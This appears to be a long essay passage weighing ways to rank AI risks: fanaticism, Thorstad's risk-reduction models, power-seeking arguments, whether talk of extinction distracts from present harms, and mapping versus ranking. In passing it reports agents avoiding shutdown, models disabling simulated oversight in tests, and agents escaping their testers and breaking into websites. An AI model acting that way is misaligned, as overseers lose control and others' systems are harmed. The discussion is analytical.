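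Other philosophers accept fanaticism because they think the alternatives are worse. Given a hypothetical choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a 99% chance of saving 100,000, most people would take the gamble. They would probably also swap it for a 98% chance of saving 10 million, since the probability barely falls and the number of lives again grows a hundredfold. After 2,000 such swaps, the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion.

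Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features. They consider a series of swaps, each of which slightly lowers the chance of a gain but makes the gain much larger. A reckless theory favors every swap, so it recommends giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. A timid theory does not favor every swap, so it sometimes permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory favors every swap but does not imply that the last gamble is better than the first option.

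Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that the reckless answer is the most plausible. One way to avoid that answer is to cap the total value a world can contain, so that each extra life adds less than the one before. But the value of saving people today could then depend on how many good lives the ancient Egyptians led, which no choice made today can affect. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, rejects the demand for a theory that covers every case. It treats formal decision theory as a tool that people can drop without being irrational when huge values make it break down.

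Each of these positions has drawbacks, and the choice between them affects the ranking. Someone who caps severity can still rank extinction above every other outcome, but has no reason to think it millions of times worse than a pandemic. If someone instead drops the formal tool when values are huge, they cannot rely on Bostrom's multiplication, because it involves 10¹⁶ lives.

### What one safer century is worth

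In *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) accepts that the multiplication is sound even at this size, and that future people have value, but still reaches a very different answer. He starts from a simple model in which every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r.

If humanity gets through this century, it gains v. It then has a chance of 1 − r of gaining another v in the next century, a chance of (1 − r)² of gaining a third, and so on. Getting through this century is therefore worth

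v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to 5v. Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves the later risks as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by f × r, so the gain is

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The risk r cancels out. When r is 20%, cutting it by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and since survival is worth 5v, the gain is 0.1v. When r is 2%, the same proportional cut raises the chance by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is still 0.1v. The cut removes more risk when the world is more dangerous, but the future it protects is likely to be shorter.

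Even removing all of this century's risk gains no more than v, the value of one century. If we measure cuts in percentage points instead of fractions, a cut of a given size is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2% and 0.05v when it is 20%.

With Bostrom's figure of a billion lives per century and a constant risk of 20% per century, getting through this century secures about 5 billion lives in expectation instead of 10¹⁶. The reduction he considers, one in 100 million, then saves an expected 50 lives instead of 100 million.

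The model is very simple, so Thorstad changed its assumptions to see whether the value would rise. The table shows what a 10% cut is worth when the risk starts at 20% per century.

| Change to the model | Value of the cut |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1v |
| Each century's value grows in proportion to elapsed time | 0.5v |
| Each century's value grows with the square of elapsed time | 4.5v |
| The 10% cut applies to every future century | about 0.56v |
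| Risk falls to 0.1% per century after 2 centuries | 16v |
| Risk falls to 0.01% per century after 2 centuries | 160v |
| Risk falls to 0.1% per century after 20 centuries | 0.4v |

Growth makes the cut more valuable, but not astronomically so while the risk stays at 20%, unless the growth is exponential. In Thorstad's formula, the expected value of the future becomes infinite if value grows forever by at least 25% per century, or about 0.2% a year. He considers endless exponential growth implausible. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

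### Whether the danger will pass

Bostrom's conclusion gets the most support from the rows in which risk falls soon. Many of its defenders believe in what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, after the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, humanity faces unusual danger now because its technology has outgrown its wisdom, but will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries.

For the case for putting existential risk first to work, the perilous period has to be short. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, and a long life ahead if they survive, should put great effort into surviving. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would do better to enjoy the time they had.

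Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting a safer future are weak. Pessimists think risk is high because technology has become so destructive, yet future technology will probably be even more powerful. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural causes are a small part of the risk. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates existential risk this century at one in six overall, and only one in 10,000 from natural causes. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists worry about technology, and it assumes that societies divide their resources optimally.

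A footnote sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, because the question is too large for the paper. This leaves a gap in the argument about AI, since a system that could destroy humanity might also, if it worked as intended, protect humanity from all other threats.

In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Matthew Rendall (2024) bases his reply partly on this possibility. He distinguishes risks such as nuclear war, which accumulate for as long as people face them, from the risk of a single transition to superintelligence, which might end if humanity survived the transition. Superintelligence may also be impossible, in which case that danger never existed. Since nobody knows that the risk is constant, he thinks it reasonable to assign a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

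On Bostrom's figures, a 5% chance of the full 10¹⁶ lives would raise the value of his tiny reduction in risk from 50 lives to about 5 million. Rendall admits that the 5% is his own subjective judgment. In an online discussion of Rendall's work, Thorstad concedes that, on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils makes reducing the risk astronomically valuable. But anyone who relies on a chance that small has to answer the fanaticism objection again. Rendall's 5% is large enough to largely avoid that objection, so the remaining disagreement is about how plausible lasting safety is.

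Economists have found a related effect. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) shows that a higher risk of extinction makes a society discount the future more heavily, which weakens its incentive to prevent extinction. Thorstad infers from his models that reducing the risk may matter less than pessimists think. The economists instead see the effect as a source of short-sightedness that institutions should correct, and suggest international coordination on AI safety as one remedy.

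### Doubts about power-seeking AI

The size of the risk matters as well as the value of the future. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a leading argument that AI might permanently disempower humanity. According to this argument, a wide range of AI systems might seek power, whatever their designers intended, because power is useful for achieving almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that this is enough to establish the danger. He points out that money is useful to him too, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. One would also have to show that AI systems are likely to want power so much that they would disempower all of humanity to get it.

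He finds that neither informal arguments nor a well-known mathematical result shows this. The result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, implies that under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. But designers don't choose a system's goals at random from all possible ones, and a system can avoid shutdown without having the goal of ruling the world.

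Thorstad concludes that doubts about the likelihood of such threats may make other causes relatively more attractive, including immediate harms from AI, poverty, global health and climate change. He also wrote *High Risk, Low Reward*, so this paper is not an independent second opinion. It argues that the case for the risk is incomplete, which does not show that the risk is low. Some of its evidence is that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave sensible answers when he asked what it would do as a superintelligence. A model's account of its own future conduct is weak evidence, especially since other models have disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests.

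Such doubts about likelihood matter much more to people who already doubt that survival would secure an astronomically long future. Suppose someone lowers their estimate of AI risk a thousandfold and concludes that a project would prevent only a thousandth as much of it as they had thought. If Bostrom valued the project at 100 million lives, it would still be worth 100,000, and few other projects could compete. But if other dangers kept the total risk at a constant 20%, its value would fall from 50 lives to 0.05.

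### What an exclusive focus would lose

If a government judged every AI policy only by its effect on existential risk, some of the resulting losses would be serious, even if talk of extinction did not distract anyone from present harms.

A government that put existential risk first would have little reason to prevent catastrophes from which humanity could recover. A war that killed 99% of today's 8 billion people would count for less than a millionth of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. The government would care about an AI-assisted pandemic with 10 million victims only if it might eventually lead to extinction. In practice, better vaccines and tighter control of pathogens would reduce the risk of both recoverable pandemics and ones that could cause extinction. But where the two called for different measures, such as hospital beds for a moderate outbreak or sealed refuges for the worst one, the government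 would always choose the refuges.

It would also neglect wrongs done to people now alive. The woman whom the hiring software rejects because of her sex has a complaint against the employer, which is just as strong however many people will live in the future. Nor does a total of lives show who bears the harm. Thorstad notes that some readers may find it impermissible, not just ungenerous, to divert resources from problems such as racial injustice and global poverty for the sake of the far future.

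The government would also lose opportunities to learn. As Price says, people who deal with novel risks can't rely on trial and error, whereas airlines and hospitals can build checklists from experience. An inspector who audits hiring software can check whether the audit worked, find out why a faulty system passed, and change the test. This gives regulators practice in getting information from developers and enforcing a decision, though it doesn't prove that a similar audit would catch a system capable of escaping human control. A regulator that worked only on extinction would have to get its most important intervention right without that practice.

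Putting existential risk first also leaves out public consent. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the most influential approach to existential risk, which they call techno-utopian, relies on a moral outlook that most people don't share. They also argue that it needlessly combines the study of how humanity might end with a particular theory of why that would be bad, and they fear that governments could use the stakes to justify dangerous exceptional measures. For example, Bostrom's calculation could seem to justify a permanent surveillance state that lowered the risk by a tiny fraction, unless the loss of freedom were itself counted as an existential catastrophe.

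Cremer and Kemp want to separate the ethics of extinction from the analysis of its causes, bring a wider range of people into the field, and make its policy recommendations more democratic. Their objection concerns who sets the priorities, so it also applies to a ranking by 272 experts. Defenders of existential risk work can answer that future generations have no vote and that short election cycles favour quick results. But some democratic institutions already try to address this, such as citizens' assemblies that represent future generations and government commissioners who protect their interests.

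### More effort or first place

Most people who work on existential risk would say that nobody is proposing such a government. They want the next dollar or researcher to go to existential risk because the world spends so little on it. Ord complains that the world spends more on ice cream. Price asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and recommends that one community work on them together. Bostrom proposed maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe only as a rule of thumb, and acknowledged that there are other moral ends.

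This fairly describes what many proponents want, although some state their view more strongly. *The case for reducing existential risks*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that "our first priority should be to survive".

Bostrom's numbers, however, give no reason to ever stop adding effort. If preventing malaria saves a life for every $2,000, a donor who accepts his calculation should pay up to $200 billion to reduce existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point before giving anything to malaria. If the risk is instead a constant 20% per century, the donor should pay at most $100,000 for the same reduction. Those who accept the first figure and still want to split their budget between the two causes need another reason, such as duties to people now alive or doubt about the calculation itself.

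The case for more effort doesn't depend on counting future people. Reducing the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone alive today by one percentage point would save 80 million people in expectation. Thorstad allows that some work on existential risk may be cost-effective for its benefits to people alive today alone, and that such work could be quite valuable at current levels of spending. If only those benefits count, spending to prevent extinction from AI has to be weighed against spending on pandemics, wars and malaria, and its priority depends on how likely extinction is and how much a given sum would reduce that likelihood.

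## The case for putting present harms first, and whether talk of extinction distracts from them

People who put present harms first want governments to prioritize harms that investigators can document over harms that people can only forecast. The Boston Globe's *AI's future worries us. So does AI's present* (2023) includes the case of Randal Quran Reid, an Atlanta man who spent nearly a week in jail after a facial recognition system wrongly linked him to the theft of purses in a state he had never visited. No one has to estimate the probability of this harm, because it has already happened. A court can compensate Reid, and a police force can stop arresting people based on a match alone.

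### Documented harms and the people who suffer them

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily M. Bender list wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography among the dangers of AI tools already on the market. They add routine discrimination in housing and health care, management software that enables wage theft, and the often traumatic work of labelling toxic material so that chatbots will not repeat it. They want policy to be based on research into such harms. They say much of what AI companies publish is impossible to reproduce and shielded by trade secrecy.

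In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) sort current harms into five kinds: algorithmic bias, false statements that AI systems make up, displacement of creative work, misinformation, and threats to privacy. Their examples include a preliminary study in which GPT-4 recommended different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race or gender, and a lawyer whom a US court fined $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

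Jecker and colleagues also make an argument about justice. Present harms fall hardest on groups that are already disadvantaged, and adding up future lives, as Bostrom does, can make those groups' claims look negligible. They contrast this with ubuntu, an ethic from sub-Saharan Africa that starts from membership of a community and may allow some partiality towards people now alive, as families put their own members first. They add that people who never exist because AI wiped out humanity "are not wronged by never having existed". These are serious objections to Bostrom's counting of future lives, but they are much weaker against the argument that extinction would kill the 8 billion people alive today, who also belong to the present community.

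The holders of this view particularly resent comparisons by size. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a post on the publisher's medical ethics blog, complains that bias and privacy hazards "look inconsequential when stacked up against human annihilation". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, made such a comparison in 2023, when CNN asked why he had not spoken up for Timnit Gebru. Google had fired Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, in 2020 after she drew attention to harms of the kind the post describes. Hinton replied that her concerns weren't "as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. The Boston Globe article criticises his remark, although its authors were research fellows at the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement.

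### Who gains from talk of extinction

Many critics go further and argue that talk of extinction serves the companies responsible for present harms. Swoboda and colleagues summarise two such charges from a 2023 editorial in *Nature*. The first is that doomsday stories encourage countries to race one another, which brings the companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The second is that these stories let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Price and Connelly quote the editorial's conclusion: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

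Jecker and colleagues describe the problem as a conflict of interest, in which a secondary interest, such as profit, tends to distort someone's judgement about a primary one. A company that sells AI has such a conflict when it advises the public on what to fear about AI. Warning about a machine that doesn't exist yet may have little effect on its business, whereas a limit on the data it collects would affect it at once. According to the Boston Globe article, AI companies have welcomed regulation in theory while resisting proposals like limits on data collection.

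*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* argues that if the executives who signed the 2023 statement believe that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. They have not done so, but that doesn't prove bad faith. An executive might sincerely expect the danger to come from a later system, or believe that a less careful rival would carry on regardless.

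The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone before the decade ends. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* replied that such speculation helps people avoid thinking about AI that obeys its users perfectly. It cited reporting that the Israeli army had used a tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, instead accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would suit the company.

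Sacks thinks that talk of extinction brings regulation, whereas *Nature* thought that it keeps regulation away. Both could be right about different rules, since a large company might welcome a costly licence that small rivals can't afford and still oppose limits on its data. But critics who say only that the talk "serves the companies" need to specify which rules they mean, because evidence for one theory will often count against the other.

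Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* doubts that the companies gain at all from such warnings. After the warnings of September 2026, politicians called for hearings and for pauses in building data centres, just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. The article argues that, as marketing, the warnings would be "a massive failure". It accepts that individual whistleblowers can profit from podcasts and book deals.

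People with a stake in AI companies have also argued against focusing on extinction. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas (a vice president at Google) and colleagues, warns that a focus on extinction could distract regulators from surveillance and disinformation. If a commercial motive discredits warnings of extinction, it should discredit Agüera y Arcas's scepticism too. The conflict of interest is better treated as a reason to check both sides' claims with people who don't work for AI companies.

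### A ranking by evidence

Putting present harms first is also a way of ranking risks. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a preprint that criticizes two well-known predictions of catastrophe, makes the ranking explicit. It divides risks into observable ones (Level 1) and speculative ones (Level 2), and urges governments to deal with Level 1.

| Level | Risk | Evidence | Tractability | Current impact |
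|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of jobs | Documented | High | More than 300 million jobs at risk |
| 1 | Amplified bias | Measured | Medium | Degraded knowledge in 95% of generative AI deployments |
| 1 | Concentration of power | Quantified | Low | Four firms control 90% of computing power |
| 2 | Misaligned superintelligence | Hypothetical | Near zero | None observed |
| 2 | AI that repeatedly improves itself | Unobserved | Currently intractable | None observed |

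The table seems to rank risks mainly by evidence, although tractability is also a stated criterion. Concentration of power is on Level 1 despite its low tractability. The line between the levels is also less clear than it looks, because "300 million jobs at risk" is a projection rather than a count of people who have lost jobs.

El Louadi also argues that people should have become more sceptical by now, since sixty years have passed without the runaway self-improvement that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. The strength of this evidence depends on when believers expected runaway improvement to happen. If it can begin only when machines do AI research about as well as people, then believers and sceptics would both have expected none in the 1970s, and its absence in that decade is not evidence for either view.

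Recent years are a better test, and El Louadi concedes that data up to 2025 don't rule out later acceleration. He was writing in November 2025. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes later incidents in which AI agents escaped the control of companies testing them and broke into other companies' websites. "None observed" therefore no longer fairly describes every warning sign, although those agents were not superintelligent.

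Some of the case for putting present harms first depends on the size of the risks. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", and if the probability is low enough, a ranking by expected harm will also put present harms first. Anyone who makes this argument should change the order if the probability turns out to be higher. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* appeals instead to urgency, which can justify dealing with a smaller harm first because it is already under way.

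Ranking risks strictly by certainty would put any documented harm ahead of any undocumented one, so a chatbot's invented court cases would outrank an engineered plague. Hardly anyone would accept that, and Richards and colleagues don't. They say that if governments were building autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction, people should do everything they could to stop them, even if the weapons had not yet harmed anyone.

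Ranking AI risks only by the harm they have already done fails most badly where the first case would be intolerable. AI-assisted pathogens would move up the list only after someone had released one. If people permanently lost control of AI, there would be no second case to prevent. Price and Connelly make roughly this complaint against *Nature*, which in their view failed to consider the consequences of being wrong. A false alarm would also waste effort, and others would suffer harm while attention was elsewhere.

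Richards and colleagues answer that people won't have to wait for a disaster before acting, because AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres. Before a superintelligent system could do without people, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories, and people could step in at each stage. In the meantime, Richards and colleagues would treat the risk like that of an asteroid strike, a known danger to the species on which governments spend relatively little.

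Checkpoints help only if someone has decided beforehand what to watch for and what to do about it, and deciding this is itself work on a future risk. Richards and colleagues accept some of this work, since they want research on existential risk to continue and deny only that it should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Regulators can also act on evidence of a hazard before they have evidence of a harm. A test showing that a model can guide novices through virology procedures would be a reason to restrict it, even if nobody had been hurt. Putting present harms first would have much smaller drawbacks if regulators accepted this sort of evidence, but they would then have to let some speculative hazards compete with documented harms.

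### The distraction argument, premise by premise

How much attention to extinction costs depends largely on whether it takes attention away from other harms. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the claim that it does as follows:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while calling for self-regulation;
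   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders concentrate their bills on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from dealing with those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether discussion of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

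Funding for generative AI increased almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted investors, and that the faster development then made people worry. They add that some of the new money could pay for work on present harms. ChatGPT probably does explain most of the increase, but stories about all-powerful machines could still have contributed a little.

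Executives are prominent in the policy debate, but so are the academics, politicians and campaigners who signed the same statement in 2023. Business leaders have long dominated policy discussions in other industries, including tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues therefore attribute the executives' prominence to the money and power they already had. They accept that lobbying for self-regulation could distract from present harms but deny that talk of extinction causes it.

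Swoboda and colleagues have weaker evidence about how public discussion is framed. They cite Google's chief executive, who called biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, and a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators. Neither example shows how companies generally talk about risk, since a company can apologise for biased pictures one month and warn about superintelligence the next. Swoboda and colleagues admit that abstract talk of future systems could distract people if it explicitly played down current harms. They think companies would be unwise to try this, because frightened voters tend to demand more regulation.

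The claim about legislation is the easiest to check. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. These examples show that politicians hadn't abandoned present harms, though such harms may still have received less attention than they would have without the talk of extinction. California's legislators, for instance, spent time debating and passing the bill that Newsom vetoed.

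Swoboda and colleagues say that even if all four effects were real, premise 2 could be false, because attention is not always zero-sum. Worry about one danger of a technology can make people notice its other dangers. But they allow that there may be some distraction, since the two concerns can call for different measures. For example, removing bias from training data might help people whom a hiring tool treats unfairly, but some accounts of existential risk imply that it would do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

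Richards and colleagues give a more direct reason to expect distraction. Governments pass only so many laws each year, academics can study only so many risks, and people take cues from one another about what deserves notice, so attention tends to concentrate on a few risks. Rules can also conflict. For example, limits on publishing AI models openly might help stop a dangerous system from spreading, but could get in the way of rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. This argument doesn't require a conspiracy or any of the four effects, but it does assume that people give AI a fixed amount of attention, so that attention to extinction takes away from other AI risks. It might instead take away from the time people would otherwise spend on football or tax policy.

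Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims behind the distraction argument are "largely unsupported". This shows only that the critics have not given enough evidence to prove their case. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so readers who worry about conflicts of interest may want to consider this one too.

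### Three experiments on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The February study had 3,000 participants in the United States, the May study had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the June study had 4,800 in the United States.

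In each study, one group read five headlines about AI's existential risks, a second read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Each headline came with a short introductory text. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

The three studies covered 19 outcomes, including support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition, but the published test of distraction focuses on three ratings. For capability, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. For likelihood, they rated the chance that it would happen within ten years. For impact, they rated how significant it would be if it happened. Of these three, participants in Study 1 rated only capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised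 that the capability question might mix likelihood with impact, so they asked about those two separately in Study 2 and about all three in Study 3.

The next table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating, with adjusted p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers adjust it upwards when they test many hypotheses, because some will look significant by chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so without an adjustment they could expect three or four false positives at the usual cut-off of 0.05 if no headline had any effect.

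| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | Not reported | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability, existential risks (1 to 10) | Not reported | Not reported | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability, immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | Not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, immediate risks (1 to 10) | Not reported | Not reported | +0.14 (0.56) |
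| Likelihood, immediate risks (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, immediate risks (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, although the effect was clear only on the five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate risks, the figures in the last four rows should be negative, but only one is. In Study 2, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance after adjustment. In Study 3, the same rating rose slightly. A rough calculation from the reported figures puts the margin of error in Study 3 at about 0.3 points either way, so its result is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42.

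Study 3 wasn't an exact repeat of Study 2, however. It had no British participants, and its participants rated a statement about each type of risk, whereas those in Study 2 rated only one, chosen at random. The earlier fall may have been due to chance or to one of those differences. Even so, three large experiments that tested for distraction found no consistent sign of it.

In Study 3, respondents also rated immediate risks well above existential ones on capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. On impact, they rated the two about equally. It seems more likely that they couldn't express the difference on a scale ending at 10 than that they consider the end of humanity about as significant as the harms AI is already doing. Experts on the MIT panel similarly couldn't give extinction a score above 5.

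These ratings also test only one kind of distraction. A participant who gave extinction a 9 could still give discrimination any rating, but a legislator who spends an afternoon on a hearing about extinction can't spend that afternoon on discrimination. Participants also read just five headlines, once, which is a weak substitute for months of news coverage. And they were members of the public on a survey website, while the critics are mostly worried about people who pass laws, award grants and commission articles.

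### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

The evidence on legislators is mixed. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects connected to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues find this unsurprising, because international meetings deal with global problems, just as climate summits concentrate on warming and leave air pollution to others. Big Technology's account of September 2026 suggests that warnings of extinction can quickly attract politicians' interest, but it doesn't identify any work on fraud or discrimination that they dropped. Showing that they dropped such work would require comparing the number of bills and hearings on present harms with the number expected without the warnings, and AI has changed so quickly that any estimate of the expected number would be contestable.

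Public opinion may also have changed since the experiments. According to the data scientist David Shor, cited in The Nation, 64% of American voters think it very or somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival. Voters could agree with that without expecting AI ever to become a threat, and they weren't asked to compare extinction with other harms. But elected politicians have more reason to respond to such fears than they had in 2024.

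Early grant figures count against the claim that talk of extinction distracts funders from present harms. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It also gave $1.1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works. That November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on current harms. But foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so a shift in their priorities might not have been visible by then. These figures also don't show how the balance between the two kinds of work has changed since, as funders of both have had time to respond.

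Critics of newsrooms object to who gets to speak as well as which risks are covered. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that journalists treated Coxon and a colleague who supported him as authorities because they worked on the technology, and rarely questioned where their claims came from. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a chance of extinction above 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Bender complains in the same article that the press either ignores critics or labels them "sceptics". The article doesn't count stories or guests, so its few examples can't establish how often this happens.

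In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions from guests' arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show. Of these, 209 concerned existential risk, 120 concerned jobs and 98 concerned AI's effect on human relationships. Existential risk was thus the largest of the three subjects, but it accounted for slightly fewer conclusions than the other two combined. This suggests that the subjects can be discussed in the same venue, but one podcast with a technical bent doesn't represent news coverage, and a snapshot can't show whether discussion of extinction displaced anything.

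### Assessing a risk and the politics of talking about it

Much of this dispute conflates assessing a risk with the politics of risk. Assessing a risk means estimating how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be. The politics of risk concerns who chooses which risks to list, who profits when people discuss them, and which futures the discussion makes seem normal. Bender is making a political claim when she says, in a BBC article excerpted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), that companies are telling people to "look over here". Her claim could be true or false whether the chance of extinction were zero or 10%.

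The two sides may have more in common in how they assess the risks than their tone suggests. Koçak and colleagues compared the computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. Both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they differ on how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Most disagreements in the podcast's debate on existential risk also came from forecasts and beliefs about causes. Evidence can bear on these, at least in principle, regardless of whether AI companies have commercial motives.

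Some critics will refuse to have that discussion because they think assigning numbers to isolated risks is already a political act. They say it favours people who are comfortable with the method and lends respectability to futures that others don't want. They have a point about the choice of list, since someone decided that the MIT panel's severity table would have no area for loneliness. But a government that declines to assess a risk still has to decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it or ban the activity that causes it. It could accept the 2023 warning as sincere and well founded, choose to tolerate the danger for now, and spend the year's effort on wrongful arrests.

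## The case for mapping risks without ranking them

Before anyone can rank AI risks, somebody has to write down what they are. People who favour mapping think this description is useful in its own right, and that ranking the risks can hide much of what it contains.

### What an unranked list keeps

Suppose a bank's risk committee has an hour to discuss a ranked list of 24 AI risks. The members will probably spend the hour on the first five or six. That is sensible if the estimates behind the ranking are good, but if they are poor, the committee has no good reason to ignore the rest. With an unranked map, it would have to consider whether each category applied to the bank.

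Mapping without ranking is most useful for rare and disputed risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes driving models trained on either American or Indian conventions for giving way to emergency vehicles. The models shared the goal of clearing a path, yet they blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios. Only 7% of the frameworks in the review mention risks like this, in which several AI systems interact, and only 3% mention the welfare of AI systems. A map can define such risks without estimating their size, but anyone ranking them has to guess their positions or leave them out, as the MIT panel's main figures left out AI welfare.

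People with different values and forecasts can also work from one map. Someone who puts the chance of losing control of AI at one in ten thousand and someone who puts it at one in five will disagree about where it belongs in a ranking by expected harm. They can still agree on what the scenario is, which capabilities a system would need, and how to test for them. Bengio and colleagues prepared their survey with a panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the European Union, and took comments from AI companies and civil society groups. They report that some economists expect new work to offset job losses while others expect large falls in employment and wages, and they don't choose between the two views. A ranking would need a single estimate of the harm to jobs, and averaging the two views might produce one that neither group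 expects.

A government also can't tell from a risk's rank why the harm occurs or who could prevent it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps six risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control, step by step from an initial hazard to the resulting harms. For an AI-assisted pathogen, a pathway might start with a model that troubleshoots laboratory procedures. A group then obtains the materials and releases the pathogen, and hospitals fail to contain the outbreak. Developers could interrupt the first step, suppliers and police the next ones, and health authorities the last. A ranking can come with such information, but Saeri and colleagues needed a separate set of questions to learn who their panel thought was responsible for each risk.

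The drawback is that someone who can afford to act on only three risks gets no help from the map in choosing them.

### Why two teams declined to rank

Bengio and colleagues caution that including a risk in their survey "does not necessarily imply a risk is likely, severe, or requires policy action". They explain that for some risks there is clear evidence of harm and of effective ways to address it, while for others both the effects and the remedies are uncertain. They also make no policy recommendations, so they have less need to rank the risks.

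The International AI Safety Report aims to help governments with what it calls the evidence dilemma. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. A ranking would not remove this dilemma and could obscure it, because a risk ranked fourth on thin evidence would look much like one ranked fifth on good evidence.

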